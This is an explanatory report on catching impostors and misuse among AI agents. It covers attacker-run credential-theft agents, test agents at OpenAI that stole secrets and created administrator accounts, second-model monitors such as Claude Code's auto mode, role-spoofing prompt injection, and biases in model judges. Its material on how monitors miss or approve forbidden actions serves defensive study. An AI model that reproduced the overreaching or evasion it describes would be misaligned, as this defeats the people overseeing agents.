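OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This may well be true, but OpenAI expanded the system after studying this incident, so the incident is not a fair test of how the system would handle a new one.

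### Credential theft in six hours

Criminals are also using agents to steal credentials, and these agents work much faster than either company responded. Google warned about this on 8 September 2026 in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). In the main case, an attacker, probably after money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems and assembled a team of agents there from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. They fixed their own technical problems and changed network addresses without a human operator.

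Drift's tokens remained valid for 12 days after the first known misuse, which is 48 times as long as this whole campaign.

The attacker also removed the clue that was strongest in the Drift case, the source address of the traffic. The agents' traffic came from the victim's own addresses, so it looked legitimate to whoever received it. A rule against Tor or any address outside the company would not have caught it.

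The pace of the activity is harder to hide. Even 2,000 credentials in six hours is more than five a minute, and few employees or agents have a reason to handle so many. An attacker could slow down to avoid attention, but that would give the defender more time.

According to SiliconANGLE, Google had not seen fully autonomous attacks used against real targets. Google's report covers the second quarter of 2026. The Hugging Face intrusion falls just outside that period, and a criminal did not run it. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in a later issue of the same series, in November, that attackers were increasingly deploying autonomous multi-agent frameworks. Any defence that depends on a person reading an alert the next morning is becoming less useful.

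### Microsoft's six detections

Microsoft Entra ID Protection, a deployed product, looks for this kind of misuse in agents whose identities a company manages through Entra Agent ID. It builds a baseline of each agent's normal activity, monitors for departures from it, and marks suspicious agents as risky. Microsoft doesn't document how much history the baseline needs, or how far an agent has to depart from it before it is marked as risky.

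Neither incident involved agents protected by Entra, so the table below shows what the six detections would probably have caught if they had covered the credentials involved.

| Detection | What triggers it | Drift theft | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar resource access | The agent targets resources it doesn't usually access | Probably missed, since Drift used Salesforce routinely | Probably caught, when they used stolen identities to read stored secrets |
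| Sign-in spike | The agent signs in more often than usual | Uncertain, since one token can cover many queries | Uncertain, since a forged token may need no sign-in |
| Failed access attempt | The agent tries to reach something it isn't authorised to use | Probably missed, since the tokens had permission | Probably caught, since systems refused several attempts |
| Sign-in by risky user | The agent signs in on behalf of a user already marked as risky | Missed, since the thief had the integration's own tokens | Possible, but only if someone already knew about the exposed tokens |
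| Confirmed compromised | An administrator confirms that the agent is compromised | Only after discovery | Only after discovery |
| Threat intelligence | Activity matches attack patterns known to Microsoft | Possible, because of the Tor addresses | Unlikely at first, since several of the methods were new |

The detections work better against OpenAI's agents than against the Drift thief. The agents were exploring, so they tried to access unfamiliar resources and were sometimes refused. The thief had a token that already granted the necessary access and used it for roughly its intended purpose.

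Of Microsoft's detections, only those for unfamiliar resource access and sign-in spikes clearly compare an agent's activity with its own past. The detection for failed access attempts depends on the agent's permissions, while the "risky user" and "threat intelligence" detections depend on information Microsoft has from elsewhere. "Confirmed compromised" records a conclusion that a person has already reached, so it isn't a detection in the usual sense.

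Entra looks for anomalies in its own records, which mostly concern signing in and gaining access. It would not necessarily detect the counting queries or the 10,000 support cases, which would be in Salesforce's logs. None of the six definitions mentions an unfamiliar address or client software, though these were the best clues in the Drift theft. Threat intelligence might cover them if the address or client was already known to be malicious. But Google published its list of the thief's addresses six days after the tokens had stopped working.

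In May 2026 all six detections were offline, meaning that Entra assessed the activity afterwards, not while the agent was signing in. An offline detection can't block the first suspicious request. It could still have helped in August 2025, when the theft lasted at least ten days, but it might have come too late for a six-hour campaign.

Microsoft's documentation defines the detections but gives no detection rate or false alarm rate for any of them. A company can estimate the false alarms by investigating every agent that Entra flags over a few months. Estimating the detection rate is harder because the company would have to stage thefts of its own agents' credentials, including one in which the "thief" does only what the agent normally does.

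### Blocking an agent automatically

An administrator can set a policy that makes Entra block high-risk agents from reaching resources or other agents. Confirming that an agent is compromised sets its risk level to high, which triggers this block. A separate option disables the agent, which prevents all its sign-ins.

Automatic blocking doesn't have to wait for someone to read an alert. On 19 July, OpenAI's alert came at 12:03, but responders didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37. In the meantime, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets at 14:43 and had created another administrator account by 16:48.

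In June, the run continued while nobody was sure whether the alert was false. OpenAI has since changed its procedure for alerts about its models' behaviour. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the tests would have stopped by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if the people it alerts don't respond.

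This rule is sensible for research, where a false alarm slightly delays an experiment. A false alarm does more harm when the agent pays salaries or answers customers. When impostors are rare, most alerts will be false, so a policy that blocks on every alert would mostly block legitimate agents. An attacker with a stolen token could also cause disruption by deliberately requesting forbidden resources until the policy shut the agent down.

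An administrator who judges an alert in Entra to be a false alarm can mark the agent as safe, which also tells the system to avoid flagging similar activity. If the administrator is wrong, the system will treat the thief's behaviour as acceptable, much as it would if an undetected impostor's activity entered a profile of normal behaviour.

Blocking the agent may also leave some of the attacker's access in place. After OpenAI's agents stole a signing key, they could create a new administrator token whenever they needed one. A different model's agents found the key material on 19 July, six days after the theft, and used it to regain administrator access. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, but that could not have been enough while the old key still worked.

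Even a late block can help if the companies that detect a theft share what they know. If the Drift thief had gone through 700 organisations at an even pace over 11 days, or about 64 a day, revoking every Drift token after two days would have spared roughly 570 of them. A block by one customer would have protected only that customer, and it might have come too late even for them, since copying a company's records may take far less than a day.

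Companies can gain time by limiting what a credential can do, without first deciding whether its user is an impostor. If Drift's token had allowed only 500 support cases an hour, copying 10,000 cases would have taken 20 hours, rather than being possible with a single query. Such a limit affects the genuine agent only when its workload suddenly grows.

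## What does a second model add as a monitor?

OWASP recommends using a second model to watch an agent, but doesn't specify how to design it. Makers of coding agents have since put such monitors into daily use, mostly to stop agents from doing things their users didn't ask for. Their designs are a useful guide for a company that wants to use a monitor to detect impostors.

### From an action to a verdict

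A monitor for the HR agent could work like this:

1. The harness, or the system that the agent calls, passes each of the agent's requests to the monitor.
2. A program adds what the monitor needs to judge the request: the agent's role, its behavioural profile, its recent actions and the messages that led to them.
3. The monitor returns a verdict. This may be a probability, a category with a severity level, or a decision to allow or block the request, with a reason.
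4. Software or a member of staff acts on the verdict.

A monitor can catch only impostors whose activity appears in the records it reads. A monitor inside the harness gets no record of a thief who uses the agent's token from a laptop, because those requests don't pass through the harness. To catch that thief, the monitor has to read the logs of the directory and payroll systems.

A monitor can judge a request before or after it takes effect. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent, the reviewer, that approves or denies any request to act outside the sandbox. In the paper's example of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer examined the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer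 way to continue in four of those seven cases and asked the user in the other three.

OpenAI also monitors its internal coding agents after they have acted. According to IT Brief Australia, the system reviews an interaction within 30 minutes of its end, assigns a category and severity level, and alerts staff. Checking afterwards doesn't slow the agent down and lets the monitor judge a whole session at once, but a delay of up to 30 minutes leaves enough time to copy sensitive data such as a payroll table.

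The designer also has to choose who sees the verdict. Codex's reviewer gives its reasons to the agent, which helps a genuine agent find an acceptable alternative. If an impostor controls the agent, the same explanation shows the impostor what to avoid next time.

Giving the monitor more to read doesn't always improve its decisions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a language model with a fixed prompt approves or blocks actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of the calls. A persuasive explanation could lead it to a wrong decision, and attackers plant instructions in the results. When Anthropic added the explanations and results, the monitor did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what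 users had asked for.

But leaving out the results can lead a monitor to approve forbidden actions. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether monitors would stop agents from cancelling computing jobs they had no permission to touch. The command contained only a job number, and the job's owner might appear only in the result of an earlier query. Even with the rules spelled out, monitors that didn't read such results approved 60% of the forbidden cancellations, compared with 4% for monitors that did.

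A command can also have effects that its text doesn't show. In one case from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user told Claude Code to deploy a project by running a particular program. Auto mode allowed it because the user had asked for exactly that, but the program also overwrote some of the source code. A monitor given a short report of which files the command changed in a sandbox had enough evidence to block it.

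### One unusual session, three kinds of monitor

Suppose the head of payroll asks the HR agent to list the programmers who worked on the payroll software last year, because they are due a bonus. The agent reads the calendar, the staff directory and two code repositories. Using the invented figures from earlier, this session has an anomaly score of 4.30, nearly six times the agent's average.

| Monitor | What it relies on | Likely verdict |
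|---|---|---|
| Statistical detector | The agent's past actions | Alert, because repository reads are rare |
| Trained classifier | Labelled sessions from impostors and legitimate agents | Depends on whether the examples include anything similar |
| Prompted judge | General training and a written description of the agent's job | Allow, because the request explains the reads |

The statistical detector would give a thief and a genuine agent the same score if they read the same repositories. A trained classifier might tell them apart if its training examples showed, for instance, that thieves copy whole repositories while genuine agents open a few files. But it needs labelled examples of impostors, and most companies have few or none.

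A prompted judge needs no examples and can consider the reason for an unusual action. This could be an advantage when monitoring general-purpose agents, which are hard to profile.

However, a thief can also supply a reason. Someone who has taken over the head of payroll's account could send the same request about bonuses, and the judge would have the same grounds for allowing it. A thief who has only the agent's token sends no message, so the repository reads would appear in the logs with no conversation to explain them. That mismatch is strong evidence of misuse, but a short program could find it by comparing the two logs, without a language model.

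### Why the agent is a weak checker

Trębacz and colleagues give one reason to pay for a second model instead of telling the main agent to watch for impostors itself. Developers optimise the main agent to complete its task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as another obstacle. The agent can also be wrong about who is giving it instructions.

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers probed a group of agents for two weeks. The agents had email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and control of their own virtual machines. One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher called Chris. Another researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and asked Ash for privileged actions. In the channel where the two had already talked, Ash checked the account's user ID, which stays the same when the name changes, and refused.

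The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record there of the earlier conversation, and it accepted the name without checking the ID. It then followed the false owner's instructions to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings and records of past interactions. The researcher was also able to rename the agent and reassign administrative access to it.

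This single case shows that an agent may use the right evidence in one conversation and ignore it in the next, but it doesn't show how often that happens. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's user ID into the agent's instructions. Having the harness compare the sender's ID with the owner's before the model reads the message would be safer still, since ordinary software will make that comparison every time.

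An attacker can also use prompt injection to pose as the user without an account. A language model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers showing which parts come from the user and which from tools. In role spoofing, the injected text imitates the markers and the style of a user's message.

*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated settings such as banking, email and calendars. Every model tested carried out the attacker's task more than 95% of the time, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did so 72.5% of the time. The tasks were ordinary, such as forwarding an email, so the models had little reason to refuse them for their content.

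Another test used tasks that were often plainly harmful. Claude Opus 5 carried out 29.7% of these when they arrived in planted text and 28.6% when the user asked directly, so it probably refused because of a request's content rather than its source. Other models were somewhat better at telling the two apart. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, followed planted requests 63% as often as direct ones. The attacker in these tests could insert any text, whereas some real tools would filter out the false markers.

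The harness always tracks which text came from the user, so an outside check can use information that the attacker can't forge. Edelman and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to estimate which source the model attributed each passage to. If the estimate differs from the true source, the check raises an alert. It separated spoofed from clean examples almost perfectly, but only someone with access to the model's internals can use it.

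### Four agents and a chessboard

*Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) compared a group of agents watching for imposters among themselves with an outside detector. Four copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro played chess as a team against Stockfish, a chess program limited to about the strength of a national-level player. On each turn the team received four possible moves of different quality, in shuffled order. Each agent analysed one move, then all four discussed the moves and voted.

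In some conditions, one of the agents was an impostor that argued for a weak move. The impostors adapted over successive rounds, and the strong impostors came from the later rounds.

The outside detector was a language model with 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It read the four analyses and one agent's message in the discussion, then estimated the probability that this agent was the impostor. It had not been trained on the strong impostors' strategies.

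Each condition had 20 games, always with the same 20 openings. After 20 moves by the team, Stockfish scored the position in centipawns, where 100 centipawns are worth one pawn. One agent playing alone had a median score of 0. These are the teams' median scores:

| Team | No defence | Warned of a possible impostor | Shown the detector's report | Warned and shown the report | Detector removes suspects |
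|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No impostor | +198 | +46.5 | +93 | +33 | – |
| One weak but honest player | +91 | +64 | – | – | – |
| Early impostor | −116 | +72 | – | – | – |
| Strong impostor | −284.5 | +145 | +30.5 | +31.5 | +262 |

The team lost 314 centipawns to an early impostor, about three times as much as to a weak but honest player, so the damage came mainly from deception rather than from the loss of one competent member.

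The warning told agents only that one of them might be an impostor, but they often behaved as if one certainly was. Honest agents accused each other, and some concluded that they themselves were the impostor. The agents also produced 57% more thinking text per turn.

Whether the warning made the teams play worse is less certain. The difference between warned and unwarned teams is statistically significant, but the test combines four measures, including how long the agents thought before voting, which nearly doubled. The warned team chose the best move slightly more often than the unwarned team (66.6% of the time compared with 65.2%) but made large errors on more turns (2.0% compared with 0.8%). With 20 games per condition, a few blunders can change the final scores a lot.

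Against strong impostors, the warning raised the mean score from −59 to +246, although the impostor's rules differed slightly between those two conditions. Without an impostor, it lowered the mean from +271 to +159. On these figures, a warning raises the mean score overall only if a strong impostor is present in more than about 27% of games, far more often than a company would expect to find one among its agents.

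### Reporting a suspect or removing it

When the detector reported to the team, each agent saw the estimated probabilities for its three teammates before voting. Against strong impostors, this raised the median from −284.5 to +30.5. The mean rose only from −59 to −28, so the benefit of reporting is less certain than it appears from the medians.

Some agents misunderstood the report. In games without an impostor, it nearly always gave every teammate a zero probability of being the impostor. Only about 9% of the agents' thought summaries mentioned the report. In 28% of these, the agent was reassured, as intended, but in 29% it treated a zero as proof that the teammate was a good analyst. Other agents read the figures as ratings of the moves, or took 0.00 to mean that the teammate was the impostor.

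The report also made agents less willing to disagree. Agents who had recommended the best move against the majority then voted with the majority in 8 of 26 cases without the report and in 22 of 26 with it. The report included an instruction to prefer moves backed by trusted teammates, which amounted to an instruction to follow the majority when the report cleared everyone.

In the last condition, the detector acted on its own verdict. Any agent it rated above 50% was out for the rest of the game, and the others got no explanation. The median rose to +262 and the mean to +221, close to the results of a team with no impostor. Le Mercier and colleagues report that the detector removed the impostor in 89% of games, after seven decisions on average. (No whole number of games out of 20 gives 89%, but eight out of nine does, so this figure may cover only some of them.)

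The detector achieved this even though it flagged only 16% of the impostor's turns in the removal games, because one flag was enough. If turns were independent, the chance of at least one flag in 20 turns would be about 97%.

Repetition increases false alarms in the same way, so this approach requires a very low false alarm rate. In games without an impostor, the detector flagged an honest agent once in 3,184 judgements. A game involves 80 judgements, so an honest team would lose a member in about one game in 40.

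The comparison between reporting and removal isn't quite fair, because the impostor stayed the same throughout the removal games but changed each turn in the reporting games. Le Mercier and colleagues therefore ran further conditions. When the impostor changed each turn, silently ignoring a flagged agent for one turn gave a median of −171.5, worse than reporting. When the impostor stayed the same, a report that carried earlier scores forward gave a median of +46.5 and a mean of +158. Removal's advantage thus seems to come from excluding the impostor permanently, not from keeping quiet about it.

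For the HR agent, the equivalent would be to suspend its token instead of warning other agents. A false alarm would then stop the agent's work until someone reviewed the case, which matters more in a company than in a game.

### A trained detector or a prompted judge?

Le Mercier and colleagues also used Gemini 3.1 Pro itself as a prompted judge, without training or examples. It read complete discussions, caught 52 of 132 impostors and wrongly accused 22 honest agents.

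When the judge cleared an impostor, it was usually because the agent seemed to be arguing in good faith for a reasonable move, and the judge expected an impostor to push an obviously bad one. When it accused an honest agent, it was usually because the agent had changed its mind during the discussion, which is a normal thing to do. Both mistakes could recur in a company. For example, a judge that expects a thief to do something blatant will miss one who reads a few payroll records with a good excuse.

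The judge did much better in a second test, in which it assessed one agent at a time. A quarter of the 960 cases involved an impostor.

| Detector | Impostors caught | Honest agents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trained 3-billion-parameter model | 86.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no examples | 86.7% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 5 labelled examples | 99.6% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10 labelled examples | 99.6% | 6.4% |

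Even without examples, the same model caught 86.7% here and 39.4% in the first test. The two tests used different inputs and different samples, so neither figure is a fixed detection rate for the model. A company would have to test its own prompt on its own cases.

The trained detector's 86.7% also overstates how well it detects new strategies. The cases covered 240 impostor strategies, and the detector had trained on 178 of them. If it recognised all of the familiar ones, it caught only 30 of the 62 new ones. In a separate test on new strategies alone, its F1 score was about 0.62, compared with 0.94 when its training had covered impostors from every round. However, it can adapt to a new strategy from 20 labelled examples, which raised its average F1 score on such strategies from 0.55 to 0.74.

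The prompted judge catches more but can't safely remove agents on its own. Its false alarm rate is 6.4%, and it judges three honest agents on each of 20 turns. If its errors are independent, it has a 98% chance of removing at least one honest agent per game.

It could be more useful for checking another detector's alerts. In the earlier example of a company with a million sessions, a monitor raised 95 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones. A judge with the ten-example error rates would keep nearly all of the correct alerts and about 640 of the false ones, raising precision from 0.94% to about 13%. This estimate optimistically assumes that the judge would do as well on company sessions as on chess, and that the sessions the first monitor wrongly flagged are no harder for the judge than others.

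The experiment covers one game, with one main model playing all the competent agents. Le Mercier and colleagues say their results need further tests before anyone applies them to other tasks. The chess impostors also have to persuade their teammates in writing, which gives a detector text to examine, but a thief with the HR agent's stolen token can read payroll records without persuading anyone.

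### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode is one of the few deployed monitors with published error rates. It lets the agent read files and edit the user's project without review. For most other actions, the monitor first makes a quick decision to allow or block the action, under instructions to err towards blocking. If the decision is to block, the monitor reviews the action again with step-by-step reasoning. A blocked agent gets the reason and can try something else, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, a person takes over.

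Anthropic measured false alarms on its employees' real traffic. It measured misses on real actions that went beyond the user's request, and on artificial attempts to steal data.

| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overreaching actions missed (of 52) | Artificial data thefts missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

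The second check removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Because there were only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

Even so, a second model does better than people who have stopped reading the approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary approval requests. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The gap may be smaller in practice, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users.

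Yang and colleagues got much worse results when they tested auto mode and its equivalents in Codex and Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent. They used tasks such as deleting old files, where the request didn't make clear whose files the agent could delete. The monitors approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that exceeded the agent's permissions. The researchers then replayed the recorded actions with and without a sentence stating what the agent was allowed to touch.

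| Monitor | Forbidden actions approved, original request | Forbidden actions approved, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The benchmark is deliberately ambiguous. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results, so the monitors could hardly have enforced them. Stronger models didn't help Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second check and auto mode treats a refusal as a block.

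A company could apply this to the HR agent by giving the monitor a written list of the systems and records the agent may use. This is probably a cheaper improvement than buying a better model. Some errors would remain, because Codex's monitor approved several actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, usually on the grounds that they would do little harm.

### Permission is a different question from identity

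Auto mode judges whether the user has authorised an action, but it does not check whether the person typing is the user. *Ajar* (2026) describes a test in which auto mode allowed every call whose instruction appeared in the user's own message. That is reasonable if the message is genuine, since people are entitled to give their agents orders, but someone who has taken over the user's session gets the same authority.

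The same problem arises when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent receives its instructions where a user's message would normally be, so everything it does looks authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the task at the handoff, when the monitor can still compare it with what the human user asked for.

Some of auto mode's rules give partial protection against an impostor because they don't depend on who is asking. For example, Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even at the user's request. It also blocks an agent that searches files for access tokens after a login fails.

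A monitor that checked identity would need different evidence, such as the account's user ID, the device that sent the request and the owner's past behaviour. It would also need different tests, because Anthropic's 17% miss rate describes genuine agents that did too much for genuine users. That rate doesn't indicate how often auto mode would miss a thief who asked for something the real user might want.

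## How far can one model be trusted to judge another?

A company that worries about its monitor's mistakes might add a second monitor. This helps only if the second catches impostors the first misses, so the company needs to know whether different models make the same mistakes.

### Shared mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same answer about 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers to each question, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models'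 mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested models as judges. Nine models from seven families (a family is a developer's group of related models) decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

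effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

In one test, nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Judges with the same individual accuracy but independent errors would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other datasets, the best single judge beat the majority vote by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

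Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent votes. The judges were models from 2025 or earlier, but given the trend Kim and Goel found, there is little reason to expect newer ones to be more independent. None of these experiments tested monitors that read activity logs, so the correlation could be different for them.

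### What a second monitor adds

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two checkers are wrong together. If the monitors miss shares p₁ and p₂ of impostors, and r is the correlation between their misses, then

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two monitors each miss 20% of impostors, they jointly miss 4% + 16% × r, where r is the correlation between their errors. With independent errors, they jointly miss 4%. If the second monitor misses 60% of the impostors that the first one missed, they jointly miss 12%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. Kohli's average correlation of 0.39 would give about 10%. In the worst case, the second monitor misses exactly the same impostors as the first, so adding it catches no more of them.

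The company also has to decide whether one alert is enough. The hypothetical monitor from the start of this account caught 16 of 20 impostors and raised 49 false alarms in 980 legitimate sessions. Suppose the company adds a second monitor with the same error rates. The table gives the expected numbers, assuming the correlation between the two monitors is the same for missed impostors and false alarms.

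| Rule | Correlation | Impostors caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 980) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | – | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| Alert if either fires | 0 | 19.2 | 95.6 | 17% |
| Alert if either fires | 0.5 | 17.6 | 72.3 | 20% |
| Alert only if both fire | 0 | 12.8 | 2.5 | 84% |
| Alert only if both fire | 0.5 | 14.4 | 25.7 | 36% |

If two monitors make independent errors, alerting when either one fires catches more impostors than a single monitor but nearly doubles the false alarms. Requiring both to fire removes 95% of the false alarms but lets through seven impostors for every four that a single monitor would miss. The more correlated the errors are, the more both rules perform like a single monitor. A company that uses a language model to check another detector's alerts is in effect requiring both to fire, and with a correlation of 0.5, the check removes only about half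 of the false alarms.

A company usually can't measure the correlation directly, because it doesn't know which impostors both monitors missed. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial test that doesn't require known impostors. The company asks each monitor, separately, whether the HR agent ran a session and whether somebody else ran it. If a monitor answers yes to both questions, one of its answers must be wrong. If both monitors answer yes to both questions, they have made the same mistake, whoever ran the session.

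The test can prove that models share some mistakes, but it misses mistakes that are consistent with each other. If both monitors say that the agent ran the session and that nobody else did, they may both be right or both be wrong. On three of the datasets that Gorbett and colleagues used, between 8% and 37% of the statements that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, but the test could prove only 2% to 11% false. A good result on this test therefore doesn't show that two monitors are independent.

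### Favouring their own answers

The best-known bias of model judges is self-preference. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to compare summaries of news articles. The models tended to prefer their own summaries to those written by other models or by people. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own summaries better, the preference became stronger, and they argued that recognition causes it.

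A judge may also prefer its own answer because the answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) therefore measured how often judges chose their own answers when those answers were wrong. Llama-3.3-70B did so 44% of the time on one set of tasks and 82% on another.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) objected in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a model that can't solve a problem may also be bad at marking answers to it, whoever wrote them. When they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, the judge often chose that one too. On average, this difficulty with marking accounted for about 90% of the self-preference in the experiments they repeated. Some models still appear to favour their own answers. On a test of general knowledge, Llama-3.3-70B chose its own wrong answers 23 percentage points more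 often than other models' wrong answers.

These were mostly older open models. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B. The answers were shown without the models' names, and adding the names slightly reduced the bias.

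Poor judging could explain part of this. A judge that ranked answers almost at random would move every answer towards the middle, which would help the two Qwen models because their answers usually came near the bottom. Random ranking can't explain the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose answers were already near the middle, or for Claude Opus 5, whose answers were near the top and would have moved down. But physicians hadn't finished reviewing the answers, so in some cases the other judges may have been wrong instead.

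Using a different model from the same family doesn't remove the bias. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models, with no judge seeing its own text. Judges still gave candidates from their own family 6.7 percentage points more support than others. Much of the effect was associated with how predictable the judge found the text. Goel and colleagues found that judges also favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after accounting for the accuracy of the models being judged.

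The bias doesn't appear in every test. *CAREBench* (2026), a child safety benchmark, found that leading models had no strong tendency to judge models from their own family more leniently. *UDA* (2025) found that some judges underrated their own answers. A company therefore has to measure the bias for its own monitor and task.

In most of these experiments, models judged which answer was better, whereas a monitor has to decide whether an action is suspicious. If familiar text also looks less suspicious to a model, a monitor could be less likely to flag an impostor's agent that runs on the same model as the monitor.

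### Judging an action in the same conversation

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested a setup closer to monitoring. They asked ten models to rate the risk or correctness of actions such as changing code or forwarding confidential email. In some trials, the model took an action and they then asked it to rate that action in the same conversation. In others, the user presented the same action in a new conversation for the model to rate.

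Models judged their own work more leniently in the conversation where they produced it than in a new one. In one test, they rated whether their own code fixed a software fault. The AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen working example gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, was 0.99 when the model rated the code in a new conversation, 0.92 when it answered a follow-up question and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in the same response. In another test, the bias made a monitor five times as likely to approve code that followed a planted instruction. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 after it had leaked the document itself.

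Telling a model that it had written the action had little effect on its own. The action's position in the conversation mattered much more, and the bias was strongest when the model had actually produced the action. A company that can afford only one model should at least run the monitor in a separate conversation and present the agent's actions there as material to review. This adds little expense, though it doesn't prevent mistakes the model would make in any conversation.

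### Recognising who wrote a text

A monitor that checks identity from text has to notice when the author changes, as well as find mistakes. For example, another model might start writing an agent's messages, or a thief might write to the HR agent from the head of payroll's account.

The evidence on whether models recognise their own writing is mixed. In Panickssery and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 was 73.5% accurate at distinguishing its own summaries from those written by two other models and by people. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later experiment by Davidson and colleagues, in which models trying to identify their own answer chose the one they judged best.

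In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with ten models. Each model wrote a tenth of the texts, then judged whether it had written each one. Accuracy averaged 82% on texts of about 100 words and 72% on texts of about 500 words, while a model that always answered no would have scored 90%. When the models had to choose the author from a list of all ten, they were right only 10% to 11% of the time, about the same as guessing. For the longer texts, 97.7% of their guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. The models' reasoning suggests that they associated good writing with these families.

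Newer models may do better. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that leading models can tell whether a person or an AI wrote a text, but says that naming the particular AI model is much harder because models' writing styles have converged.

Models can also react to their own writing without being asked about it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that models predict the next word with more certainty after their own text than after another model's. The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. Models could also report when someone had replaced the start of their response with other text, but through a different internal mechanism. A model that answers a direct question about authorship poorly may therefore still have information about who wrote the text.

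Training helps a model identify who wrote a text. In Panickssery and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognised their own summaries more than 90% of the time after training on 500 examples. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) describes a trained classifier that identified, with 97.1% accuracy, which of five chat systems had written a text. Even a simple model that counted words and pairs of words reached 85.5%. A company that wants to know which of a few models wrote its agent's messages should probably train a small classifier instead of asking a large model.

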